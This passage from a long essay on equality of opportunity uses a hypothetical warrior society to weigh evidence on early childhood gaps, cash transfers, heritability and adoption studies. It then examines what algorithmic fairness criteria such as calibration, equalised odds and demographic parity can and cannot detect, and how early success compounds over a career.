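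Agostinelli and Wiswall, in *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation*, contradict the example. Using American data, they estimate that parents' investments at ages five and six add substantially more to the skills of children who start with less skill. Heckman and colleagues mention other evidence that investment does more for the less skilled at early ages and more for the more skilled later on. If that is the general pattern, reformers in a warrior society would achieve most by investing in toddlers, because sword tutoring shortly before the contest would do more for those who are already more skilled.

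### Gaps at school entry

In the United States, the differences are large before any school selects its students. Cunha, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating, Bounding, and Decomposing the Effects of a Parent-Directed School Readiness Program* that children from low-income families start kindergarten roughly one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are) behind their higher-income peers in reading and mathematics. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the average low-income child scores higher than only about one in six higher-income children. The gaps persist as the children move through school.

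Cunha and Heckman had earlier described the same pattern in cognitive test scores and in traits such as motivation. Gaps between social groups open early and stay roughly the same size through the school years, and differences in school quality do little to change them. By a Brookings measure, about six in ten white children and four in ten Black children are ready for school at school age, and being ready strongly predicts finishing high school with reasonable grades.

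These facts fit the second premise well, but they would also fit if well-off parents were only passing on good genes. Cunha and Heckman report that the gaps largely disappear once researchers adjust for family background, such as the parents' education and the mother's ability. This doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because an able, educated mother influences her child through both her genes and her conversation. To tell them apart, researchers have to change some children's upbringing and measure the effects.

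### What happens when someone intervenes

Researchers measure a programme's effect with randomised trials. A lottery decides which children get the programme, so any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the programme.

Many such programmes work at first. China REACH improved children's language, cognition, fine motor skills, and social and emotional development. Cunha and colleagues evaluated JumpStart, which a school district near Houston runs to help parents prepare their children for school. Across three yearly cohorts, children whose families won the offer scored 7.6 percentage points higher on a test that followed the programme's curriculum, and their parents' investment in them was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Because the test covered what the district asked parents to teach, the result shows that parents can teach that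 material but doesn't establish a general gain in ability. In the researchers' model, the measured increase in parental investment explains only about a quarter of the effect. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty policies, recommends programmes of this broad kind in *Play, talk, thrive*, which help parents interact with babies and toddlers in stimulating ways.

The gains often shrink later. Cunha and Heckman cite evidence that minority children in Head Start, the American federal preschool programme, lost ground after they left it and returned to disadvantaged surroundings. *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior Through Sixth Grade* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 children from low-income families who had applied to Tennessee's free preschool classes, which admitted children by lottery. The children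 with places started school ahead, but by sixth grade they had lower state test scores and more disciplinary trouble than the children without places.

Cunha and Heckman think early gains can fade because early investment needs later investment to follow it up. In the made-up rule, too, a lead of two points is worth little if there are no lessons for it to improve. Heckman and colleagues add that children outside a programme keep learning from parents, friends and ordinary life, so the comparison group may catch up without the treated children losing anything. They also suspect that tests at different ages measure different skills under the same name, so an early gain may not have vanished. None of this explains why children in the Tennessee programme did worse than the comparison group. Something about those classes, or about what the other children did instead, must have mattered.

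Early programmes can have other lasting benefits even when gains in test scores fade. The Perry Preschool Program, a small randomised experiment with disadvantaged children in Michigan, did not raise their IQs as adults. According to Cunha and Heckman, it did raise their achievement scores and employment, and they got into less trouble.

On the whole, the fade-out counts against the idea that a year of preschool can undo an unequal childhood. It is much weaker evidence against the premise, which concerns everything that parents provide over sixteen years, including the years after preschool. Still, these trials cannot rule out the view that the gap is mostly inherited, because someone who held that view would also have expected the effects of short programmes to fade.

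### The cash trial

The effects of programmes may fade because the programmes treat a symptom, and poor families mainly need money. The best test of this idea so far is Baby's First Years, an American trial. In 2018 and 2019 its researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the federal poverty line from maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, greater Omaha and the Twin Cities of Minnesota. They randomly assigned 400 mothers to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20 a month, on a debit card, to spend as they liked.

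*The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 891 of the children at age four. By then the first group's mothers had received about $16,000 each and the second group's less than $1,000. The researchers had named seven outcomes in advance, including vocabulary, self-control, behaviour problems, early literacy and fast brain activity. The two groups did not differ on any of them by more than chance could explain, though the sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted a direction for six of the outcomes, and only two of those differed in the predicted direction.

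Other measurements in the trial make the result more puzzling. The mothers with more money spent more on books and toys, and they read and told stories to their children more. They reported no less hardship or stress than the other mothers.

Noble and colleagues consider several possible explanations without choosing one. The money raised family income by only about 14% over the first three years, and inflation reduced its value. The monthly payments may also have seemed small in 2021, when pandemic relief and tax credits made these mothers eligible for around $15,000. The effects may take longer than four years to appear. Tax credits and welfare reforms of similar size raised school achievement in earlier studies, which Noble and colleagues cite as evidence that the payments were not too small, though these studies were not randomised trials of cash alone. They also suggest that money by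 itself may do little for young children's development.

Later results have changed the picture only a little. After one year, the researchers had seen signs of more fast brain activity in the higher-payment group. At age four, Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues found no difference in the combined measure they had chosen in advance, though an exploratory analysis found somewhat more activity in one frequency band (*The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity*). In September 2026, *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, an announcement from Duke University's population research institute (DUPRI), reported a small difference in chemical markers on the children's DNA, with the higher-payment children showing a pattern that researchers associate with slower ageing and better adult health. Nobody yet knows whether the difference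 will last, and the groups still did not differ in cognition or behaviour. The researchers plan further tests at ages six and eight (Baby's First Years, *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life*, 2026).

The size of the payments limits what the trial shows about the second premise. A warrior's family and a non-warrior's family differ by far more than $313 a month, and they also differ in food, confidence, acquaintances and knowledge of fighting. Even with the payments, nearly all the families in the trial were below twice the poverty line. The trial is therefore strong evidence that modest cash in the first four years doesn't improve test results at age four, but weaker evidence that family position doesn't matter. It is still a reason to be cautious about the phrase "parental income gap", since the gap may be due more to things that go along with income than to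 income itself.

### The heredity objection

One of those things is genes. Quillette's *What Does Genetic Research Tell Us About Equal Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2018) objects that genetics accounts for most of the systematic differences between people and that the effects of environment are random. If environmental effects were random, they wouldn't follow parents' position, which would seriously weaken the second premise. Warriors' children would win because they had inherited genes for strength.

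Much of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in a trait, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes and use it to calculate the trait's *heritability*, the share of its variation within a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies typically find that the heritability of adult IQ is half or more.

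Heritability within a group does not explain why one group does better than another. If every warrior's child ate equally well and every other child went equally hungry, diet couldn't explain any of the differences in strength within either caste, and heritability within each could approach 100%. Hunger might still explain the entire gap in strength between the castes.

Heritability also varies with circumstances. Bronfenbrenner and Ceci (1994), in *Nature-Nurture Reconceptualized in Developmental Perspective*, proposed that it rises with the strength of proximal processes, the interactions between a child and its surroundings through which genes take effect. On this hypothesis, children who get little stimulation never develop some of the abilities their genes would have made possible. Turkheimer and colleagues (2003), in *Socioeconomic Status Modifies Heritability of IQ in Young Children*,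 found something like this among seven-year-old American twins. In the poorest families, the shared home accounted for about 60% of the variation in IQ and genes for almost none, while in affluent families it was nearly the reverse. When Tucker-Drob and Bates (2016) pooled many studies in *Large Cross-National Differences in Gene × Socioeconomic Status Interaction on Intelligence*, the pattern held in the United States but not in Western Europe or Australia, perhaps because poverty is less harsh there. If Bronfenbrenner and Ceci are right, heritability would rise in a society that gave every child an excellent upbringing, so high heritability does not show that upbringing never mattered.

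Adoption studies separate the effects of birth and upbringing more directly. Cunha and Heckman cite a study of infants adopted out of severely deprived Romanian orphanages, in which children who left later did worse on cognitive tests at age six. Few children in rich countries experience such extreme neglect, so a small French study is more useful for understanding ordinary class differences. In *Assessment of Effects of Socio-Economic Status on IQ in a Full Cross-Fostering Study*, Capron and Duyme (1989) studied 38 adopted children who had been born to either very well-off or very poor parents and raised by either very well-off or very poor adoptive parents. Children raised in well-off homes had IQs about 12 points higher than those raised in poor homes, and children born to well-off parents had IQs about 16 points higher than those born to poor parents.

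At face value, upbringing accounts for a little over two fifths of the gap between those extremes. The figure is uncertain because it is based on only 38 children. It may also be too low, since the part attributed to birth includes the effects of pregnancy and of anything else that happened before adoption.

A much larger Swedish comparison supports this. *Family Environment and the Malleability of Cognitive Ability* (Kendler, Turkheimer and colleagues, 2015) used military conscription tests to compare 436 sets of full brothers in which the biological parents raised at least one brother and adoptive parents raised another. The adopted brothers, who usually went to better-educated homes, scored 4.4 IQ points higher on average. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so genetic differences are unlikely to explain the gap.

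Genetic data from families can show effects of upbringing that twin studies miss. A parent passes on only half of his or her genes to a child. *The Nature of Nurture* (Kong et al., 2018) found that in Iceland, the gene variants parents did not pass on still predicted how much schooling their children got, about 30% as strongly as the variants the children inherited. The likely reason is that these variants affect the parents and therefore the home they provide. Part of the 30% may come from people marrying others like themselves. Even so, some of what looks like inheritance in simpler genetic studies is due to upbringing.

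Upbringing explains a real part of the class gap in IQ, and inheritance probably explains a real part too. Nobody has a single estimate of their shares that holds for every country and every ability, and one is unlikely to exist because heritability varies so much with circumstances. Skills that people must learn from someone, such as Latin or swordsmanship, presumably depend more than IQ does on who had a teacher. The premise is true if it means that developed ability depends partly on opportunities that follow parents' position, but not if it means that nothing else explains why successful people's children succeed.

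### If a large part were inherited

If a large part of ability is genetically inherited, the implications depend on one's conception of equal opportunity. The size of the inherited part matters least to formalists, who accept any honestly run contest, whether the warriors' children owe their strength to genes or to better food.

Rawlsians have the most reason to separate talent from upbringing, because their principle compares only children of equal talent and willingness. If warriors' children won purely because they had more native talent, the result would not violate the principle, even if they took nearly every place. A Rawlsian therefore needs to estimate how much of their success comes from upbringing to show a violation. The inseparability claim makes this harder, because it means nobody can identify individual children who had equal native talent. But the adoption studies suggest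 that we can still estimate roughly how much of the average gap is unfair by Rawls's standard. Rawls also had a separate principle, that inequalities must benefit the worst-off. By that standard, a society that gives its fighters everything worth having looks bad however they became strong.

Luck egalitarians regard genes as brute luck, just like parents' money, so if a large part of ability were inherited, their remedy would change but their complaint would not. The Quillette article emphasizes genes but takes a partly similar view, suggesting that people with good genetic luck "do not merit anything" and that learning easily is its own reward. Fishkin's claim about layers might seem more threatening to luck egalitarians, because it leaves little room for the responsible choices their view relies on. Albertsen (2015), in *Joseph Fishkin*, a review of *Bottlenecks*, is not convinced that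 this defeats them. He suggests that if genuine effort turned out not to exist, luck egalitarians could work out what their view requires in a world without it.

Williams's test was whether a disadvantage can be cured, and inherited disadvantages often can be. Cunha and Heckman mention babies born with a cataract, which some children inherit. Surgery within the first year can save the sight in that eye, but a child who waits longer will be blind in it.

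## What fairness tests for algorithms detect and what they miss

By the age of sixteen, food, lessons, parents and genes have done much to shape a child, and a selector can judge only the result. The argument's fifth premise is that a selector can meet every formal fairness criterion while its choices still reflect the advantages of birth. Computer scientists have defined these criteria precisely, so anyone can check the premise with arithmetic.

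Suppose that 10,000 sixteen-year-olds enter the warrior contest, which has 1,000 places. Of these, 1,000 are warriors' children and 9,000 are not. A child counts as strong here if he or she truly meets the standard for a warrior, and weak otherwise. Among the warriors' children 600 are strong, and among the others 400 are. The base rate is the share of a group that truly meets the standard at the moment of selection, so it is 60% for the warriors' children and about 4.4% for the rest. These figures are invented, and they assume more strong children among the poor than Williams's story does.

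An algorithm that makes no mistakes picks exactly the 1,000 strong children. Warriors' children, who are a tenth of all children, then get 60% of the places and are 13.5 times as likely as other children to get one.

### Six criteria

The test many people would try first is *blindness to group*, which requires the algorithm to decide without using who a child's parents are. Its decision is Ŷ = f(X), where the features X leave out the child's group and Ŷ is 1 if it picks the child and 0 if it doesn't. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider this ineffective because other features often reveal the group. For example, a record of private fencing lessons would identify many warriors' children almost as well as a family name.

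Blindness can also backfire. Arif Khan and colleagues describe the American "Ban the Box" campaign, which sought laws to stop employers from asking about criminal records at the first stage of hiring. Field studies showed that employers without this information guessed at it from group membership, which hurt young Black men with clean records and helped white applicants with records. The perfect warrior algorithm measures strength directly, so it does not rely on such guesses, and adding data on candidates' parents would not change its selections.

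The other criteria are statistical. Let A be a child's group (w for warriors' children, o for the others), let Y be 1 if the child is strong and 0 if not, and let S be the algorithm's score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and Hardt and colleagues define the criteria in terms that translate to the contest as follows:

- *Calibration*: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = w) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = o) for every score s. Children with the same score are equally likely to be strong, whoever their parents are.
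- *Predictive parity*: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = w) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = o). The children whom the algorithm picks are equally likely to be strong in both groups. This likelihood is the precision, or positive predictive value (PPV).
- *Equalised odds*: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = o) for both y = 1 and y = 0. Statisticians call a strong child's chance of a place the true-positive rate (TPR) and a weak child's chance the false-positive rate (FPR), and both must match across the groups.
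- *Equal opportunity*: the same condition for y = 1 only, so that just the true-positive rates must match. Hardt and colleagues chose this name, which is confusing because the criterion is far narrower than the political ideal.
- *Demographic parity*: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = o). The algorithm picks the same share of each group.

These tests all compare one group with another, so somebody has to choose the groups. Derr and Williamson (2025) argue in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* that researchers have largely left this choice unexamined. A society that recorded its children's sex and religion but not their parents' rank could check its selection of warriors for demographic parity every year and find nothing wrong, as long as it selected both sexes and every religion in proportion.

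### What the perfect algorithm passes

The perfect algorithm can give every strong child a score of 1 and every weak child a score of 0. These scores are calibrated, because everyone with a 1 is strong and nobody with a 0 is. Its precision and true-positive rate are 100% in both groups, and its false-positive rate is zero in both. It therefore meets every criterion that compares its decisions with the truth about the children.

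The algorithm fails only demographic parity, because it selects 60% of the warriors' children and 4.4% of the other children. It would also fail the looser four-fifths rule from American discrimination law, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Under that rule, the warriors' children could get at most 121 of the 1,000 places.

The other criteria miss the gap because they compare only children who already have the same strength or the same score. Equalised odds compares strong children with strong children and weak with weak, so it misses the harm poverty had already done by weakening many non-warriors' children who would otherwise have been strong. Calibration compares children with equal scores, and a child weakened by hunger has a low score that correctly predicts how he will fight.

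Hardt and colleagues intended their criterion to allow this. They object to demographic parity partly because it rules out a perfect predictor, which they say "can hardly be considered discriminatory". The selector in the warrior example discriminates against nobody, so the example does not refute them. But their criterion cannot replace Rawls's principle. Arif Khan and colleagues report that computer scientists have offered both demographic parity and equalised odds as versions of fair equality of opportunity, on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally common in every group. If that assumption is true of the warrior society, the perfect algorithm meets equalised odds while the society violates Rawls's principle. Equalised odds could express the principle only if Y stood for native talent rather than strength at sixteen.

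Equalised odds also does not limit how many places the warriors' children get. A selector could fill 500 places at random from the strong children, then draw lots among everyone left for the other 500. In both groups, a strong child would have about a 53% chance of a place and a weak child about a 5% chance, so the selector would meet equalised odds. It would admit 337 warriors' children on average. Drawing lots for every place would also meet equalised odds and would admit about 100, while the perfect algorithm admits 600. Of these three selectors, the most accurate passes on the most parental advantage, as expected from the third premise.

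The third premise applies only when the errors favour nobody, because errors that favour warriors' children can be worse than accurate selection. Suppose the selector ignores the contest, gives every warrior's child a score of 0.6 and every other child a score of 0.044, and fills the places from the highest score down. The scores are calibrated, because 60% of the children with the higher score are strong and 4.4% of those with the lower one are. All 1,000 places go to warriors' children, 400 of them weak, as under the hereditary rule. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a machine learning textbook, warns that a model can be "egregiously inaccurate" and still calibrated. Equalised odds would detect the bias here, because strong warriors' children are certain to get a place and other strong children have no chance of one.

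Demographic parity is the only one of the six tests that detects the inequality the reformers complain about, but Hardt and colleagues point out that a selector can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Here that could mean taking 100 strong children from warrior families and 900 children from other families by lot, about 40 of whom would be strong. That selection would do little to show that people from non-warrior families can fight.

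All the statistical criteria also overlook people who never apply, which *Relative notions of fairness* illustrates with loans. If half of the non-warriors' children, strong and weak alike, thought the contest hopeless and stayed at home, the perfect algorithm would pick the 200 strong ones who came. It would still accept 4.4% of the applicants from that group and score the same on every criterion, although 200 strong children had missed their chance.

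### When the algorithm makes mistakes

No real test is perfect, so suppose that an algorithm finds 90% of the strong children in each group, and that 90% of its picks in each group are strong.

| | Warriors' children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, picked | 540 | 360 |
| Weak, picked | 60 | 40 |
| Strong, rejected | 60 | 40 |
| Weak, rejected | 340 | 8,560 |

The algorithm has the same true-positive rate and precision for both groups. But it picks 60 of the 400 weak children of warriors (15%) and only 40 of the 8,600 other weak children (about 0.47%). A weak child is about 32 times as likely to get a place by mistake if his parents are warriors.

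This follows from the base rates. In a group of N children with base rate p, there are pN strong children, and the algorithm picks TPR × pN of them. For every strong child among its picks there are (1 − PPV)/PPV weak ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of weak children it picks, and dividing by the number of weak children in the group, (1 − p)N, gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

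The false-positive rate is 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 15% for the warriors' children and 0.0465 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.47% for the others. The rates differ only because the groups have different values of p/(1 − p), the number of strong children for each weak one. The selector therefore cannot equalize the false-positive rates while precision and the true-positive rate are fixed at 90% for both groups. Raising the others' rate to 15% would mean admitting 1,290 weak children from that group, more than there are places.

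Chouldechova used this formula to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that its high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right in the data from Broward County, Florida, where the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. By the formula, a tool with equal precision and equal true-positive rates for these two groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for the Black defendants. A false positive harms the defendant here, whereas in the warrior contest it gives a contestant an undeserved place.

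An imperfect algorithm that makes yes-or-no decisions can sometimes satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds when base rates differ, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* states that only a perfectly accurate tool can. Suppose the algorithm picked 540 strong warriors' children and 360 strong others, and left the remaining 100 places empty. It would miss a tenth of the strong children in each group, but it would meet both criteria because its precision would be 100% and its false-positive rate zero in both groups. A selector who cares more about never admitting a weak warrior than about filling every place could therefore avoid the conflict between the two criteria.

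Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is a strong form of calibration, in which 70% of the children who score 0.7 in each group are strong. The second is that the average score of strong children is the same in both groups, and the third is that the average score of weak children is too. An algorithm can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

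A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of strong children and y the average score of weak ones. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. The right-hand side is then 0/0, and p can take any value.

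Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximately meeting the fairness conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Researchers are still working out how much approximate fairness is possible within these limits. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, study relaxed versions of calibration and equalised odds that let the groups differ by a limited amount.

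The warrior society's base rates are far from equal, so only a better algorithm could ease the conflict. If engineers raised both precision and the true-positive rate from 90% to 99%, the false-positive rates would fall to 1.5% and 0.05%, and the gap between them would shrink from about 14.5 percentage points to about 1.5. An auditor who looked only at these rates would report great progress, even though the warriors' children would still have 600 of the 1,000 places.

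### Whether unequal life chances cause the conflict

Arif Khan and colleagues rely on these theorems when they claim that, without fair life chances, no contest can both reward the past and correctly estimate the future. They use a group's base rate as a proxy for its members' life chances. In their account, calibration and predictive parity express the aim of rewarding the past, which they associate with formal equality of opportunity. Equal error rates express the aim of correctly estimating the future, which they associate with Fishkin's formal-plus.

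The perfect algorithm is an exception to this claim, and comparing it with the 90% algorithm shows why. The conflict appears when accuracy drops, even though no one's childhood has changed. It arises from different base rates combined with error, so its absence does not show that life chances are fair.

Base rates can also differ for reasons that have little to do with opportunity. Kleinberg and colleagues mention medical tests for conditions that are more common in one group than another, and advertisements for professional football, which tends to attract more men than women. The same theorem applies to a fallible test for a disease that mostly affects men. Conversely, if non-warriors' children reached a base rate of 60% by training twice as hard on half the food, the conflict would disappear even though they had been badly treated.

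The contrast between rewarding the past and estimating the future is also doubtful, because in Chouldechova's definitions Y is what a person goes on to do, for both predictive parity and error rates. The two criteria use the same facts but matter to different people. An officer cares about predictive parity because he wants to know how many of his recruits will turn out to be strong, while a strong child cares about error rates because she wants to know how likely the algorithm is to pick her.

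Because real tests make mistakes, the fairness criteria conflict when groups have different base rates. Where base rates differ because some children had worse food and schools, those differences in childhood are part of the cause of the conflict. Giving every group the same base rate would make it possible to meet all the criteria, and no adjustment to the algorithm could do that. *Relative notions of fairness* similarly holds that the impossibility theorems are more than a quirk of statistics and that they "reveal moral dilemmas". Ben Green and Lily Hu are more sceptical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their objection that treating an incompatibility between statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The case of the perfect algorithm also supports their objection, since the statistics there are compatible and the society is still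 unfair.

### A biased test or an accurate test of unequal preparation

The comparisons so far assume that somebody knows which children are really strong, and they work well when that is true. Suppose the contest includes a ceremonial sword dance that warriors teach their children at home and that has no use in battle. Because of the dance, 100 weak children of warriors finish ahead of 100 strong children from other families. The algorithm now picks 700 warriors' children, of whom 600 are strong, and 300 others, all strong. Its true-positive rates are 100% for warriors' children and 75% for the others, and its precision is 86% and 100%, so anyone who checked either criterion would notice the difference.

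If places were allocated in proportion to group size, the warriors' children would have 100. They have 700, which is 600 more. Removing the dance takes away 100 of these extra places. The other 500 come from real differences in strength, so making the test more accurate cannot remove them. Demographic parity detects all 600 but does not show how many are due to the dance. Equalised odds and predictive parity detect only the effect of the dance.

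This division depends on having accurate records. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, one of which the police arrest more often for the same crimes. A model that learns from arrests would then wrongly rate that group as more dangerous. In the warrior society, prejudiced officers might record 100 strong non-warriors as failures and 100 weak children of warriors as successes. An algorithm that matched those reports perfectly would pick 700 children of warriors and pass every criterion that compared its decisions with the reports.

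Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, provide a vocabulary for this problem. They distinguish the *construct space*, which contains the qualities the selector would like to judge, from the *observed space*, which contains the measurements, and from the *decision space*, which contains the outcomes. A college may want intelligence and have only an IQ score. Since nobody can look into the construct space directly, people have to make assumptions about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two common ones:

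- "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements match the real qualities closely.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same real qualities, so that any large gap in the measurements must come from how people made them.

Each assumption supports a different remedy. If measurements are accurate, a selector can treat similar people similarly by giving similar decisions to people with similar measurements. If the groups are really equal, equal outcomes are what an unbiased process would have produced. Friedler and colleagues also explain that when a selector equalises outcomes for groups that do differ, better-qualified members of one group receive worse decisions than less-qualified members of the other. Both assumptions can also be false, because a test can exaggerate a real difference, as the sword dance does.

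*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the choice people often describe as one between individual and group fairness is really a disagreement over whether to trust the measurements. One can trust or distrust them at either level. Someone who trusts them could compare individuals by their scores or check calibration between groups, while someone who thinks they are skewed could adjust the comparison between individuals. *Relative notions of fairness* suggests, for instance, that an SAT score of 1200 earned under poor conditions might count the same as 1400 earned under better ones.

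In the warrior society, "we're all equal" is false as a claim about strength at sixteen, because Fishkin stipulated that the warriors' children really are better fighters. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading, on which the groups do differ but the selector should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as a bad neighbourhood school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the two readings call for different reforms. On the factual reading, the test is wrong and needs correcting, while on the moral reading, the test is right and the problem is the children's upbringing. A reformer who confuses them might spend years changing the test and leave the children underfed.

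Whether a selection test is biased depends largely on what the selector wants to measure, and as of when. In Friedler and colleagues' college example, an admissions office might look for applicants' ability at the time of application, their potential at birth, or the ability they would have had if their class backgrounds had been equal. Similarly, a contest for army recruits could accurately test strength at sixteen and still be a badly biased test of what the children could have become. Wealthy families who call the contest unbiased and reformers who call it biased can therefore both be right, if they have different qualities in mind. But if Fishkin is right that nobody can subtract a person's past advantages, no one can build the test the reformers want. And even if the contest is biased in the reformers' sense, it doesn't follow that an army should select recruits on what they could have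 become.

Data on scores, groups and outcomes cannot always show whether a selector is unfair, however much of it is collected. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two imaginary scoring systems. One combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with a feature that merely marks the group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. The other uses a single feature that directly affects the outcome and differs between groups, such as wealth in a loan decision. They chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes followed exactly the same pattern in both systems. Any criterion based only on those three things must therefore rate both systems the same, though the first looks like profiling by ancestry and the second does not. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what the features mean and what causes what.

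### What remains useful

*Relative notions of fairness* argues that these criteria, though they miss much, are "one facet" of fairness and can serve moral goals alongside procedural protections. Each has a practical use. If a selector adds points for warriors' children out of favouritism, those children will fight worse than others with the same score, and a calibration check will reveal it. A high rate of wrongful rejections in one group shows whom the algorithm's mistakes harm. Hardt and colleagues add that equalised odds gives the selector a reason to improve the test, because the criterion limits the selector's performance to what the test can achieve for the group it predicts worst.

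Philosophers still disagree about which criterion fairness requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia surveys their recent work. Brian Hedden defends calibration within groups because he thinks a score should be equally good evidence whoever receives it. Hu objected in 2025 that an imperfect algorithm calibrated for one pair of groups will be uncalibrated for some other groups to which the same people belong. In the warrior society, scores might be calibrated for warriors' children and others but not for eldest sons or people from a particular valley. Benjamin Eva proposes that each group's average score should track its base rate. Fairness would then require a large gap in scores between warriors' children and others.

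Other proposals concern how much the selector cares about each group. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. The 90% algorithm gives no such evidence, because the ratio is 60 to 60 for warriors' children and 40 to 40 for the rest. Deborah Hellman regards a difference in this ratio only as a hint, partly because base rates affect it. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone object to models that are less accurate for disadvantaged groups when their makers could reasonably improve them. The 90% algorithm is right about 99% of the non-warriors' children and 88% of the warriors' children, so this objection does not apply. That is mostly because it is easy to be right about a group in which hardly anyone is strong. But Lazar and Stone also insist that past injustice matters when judging a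 model, which brings them closer to the reformers.

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, argues that designers need a theory of justice to choose between fairness criteria. He uses Rawls's theory to recommend the criterion that matters most to the most vulnerable group. This is sensible advice for designers who must choose, but whichever criterion they pick will still test only the algorithm's decisions, not the differences in upbringing that came before them.

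In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) separate predicting something about people from deciding who should get what in light of the prediction, two tasks that fairness criteria tend to combine. They argue that criteria such as equalised odds suit decisions that give people what they deserve, but fail when the aim is to meet needs or help the worst-off first. An accurate test of strength does not have to reward the strong. If the society gave the test to six-year-olds and sent extra food to those with the lowest scores, the same accuracy that now favours the warriors' children would direct help to the children who now lose.

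## How success at one selection feeds the next

The warrior society rewards its strongest sixteen-year-olds instead of feeding its weakest children. The argument's fourth premise is that winning brings further opportunities to the winners and their children. If it did not, unequal childhoods would decide one contest and have no further effect.

### Advantages after the contest

Arif Khan and colleagues describe a snowball effect in which the "before" and "after" problems compound each other. Privileged candidates win early, and the training they gain helps them win again, while the losers fall further behind. Khan and colleagues also call this "discrimination laundering", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. An employer who hires the most experienced applicant isn't discriminating, but that applicant may have the experience only because an earlier employer discriminated.

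Chambers gives the example of two eighteen-year-olds, Jeremy and Jason, who have similar talents, families and schooling. Both apply to Oxford, which has room for only one of them and takes Jeremy. Jason goes to a less prestigious university that spends less time teaching undergraduates. They work equally hard and get the same class of degree, but employers prefer Jeremy because they believe Oxford graduates have skills that make them better employees. His first job gives him important clients and expensive courses, so when both apply for a senior post five years later, he is by far the better candidate.

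Many egalitarians examine everything that happened to a person before eighteen and very little of what happens afterwards. Chambers calls the point where they stop the Moment of Equal Opportunity, and notes that more egalitarian theories are more likely to have one. Fishkin thinks no age is right for such a moment. As Brookings puts his view, there is "no fair place to put the starting gate", because people keep developing and each outcome is also an opportunity.

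This creates a conflict between rewarding performance and equalising opportunity. Suppose a society gave all its children the same upbringing until sixteen and then held the contest. If only the winners get years of training, the two groups have unequal opportunities from then on. To prevent this, the society would have to give the losers the same training, but then there would be little reason to try to win. Chambers concludes that egalitarian theories are inconsistent if they equalise opportunity at only one moment, but that equalising it throughout life is unworkable because it raises serious problems of knowledge, efficiency and incentives.

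Someone who asks only for selection on merit will find nothing wrong with Jeremy's career, since the better candidate won at every step. The reformers have no complaint about birth either, because the two men came from similar families. An advantage that grows within one career matters to them if the first win depended on birth, as it does in the warrior society, or if Jeremy's children start ahead of Jason's.

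### Training, resources and records

One success leads to another most directly through the training that winners receive. Suppose two children finish 1,000th and 1,001st in the warrior contest, almost equal in strength, and only the first gets four years of weapons training. When the army chooses its captains from all twenty-year-olds, she will be much the better fighter, and an accurate selector will prefer her. The army's training will have turned a tiny difference into a large one, even though the army misjudged nobody.

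Winners also pass resources to their children. In an economist's model described in The Public Interest, people had to rely on their families to pay for their training. In the long run, economic inequality in the model came to reflect the advantages of birth and had no necessary connection with differences in innate ability. Parents also pass on advantages other than money. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of a machine learning textbook, points out that property taxes pay for most American schools, so those in wealthy neighbourhoods tend to have more funds. They also tend to attract better-qualified teachers.

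Acquaintances matter too. The same chapter cites an observational study of mostly white firms, in which recruiting through employee referrals was associated with a nearly 75% lower probability of a Black hire than advertising in newspapers. The study controlled for where people lived and firm size, among other things, but firms that rely on referrals may differ in ways it did not measure.

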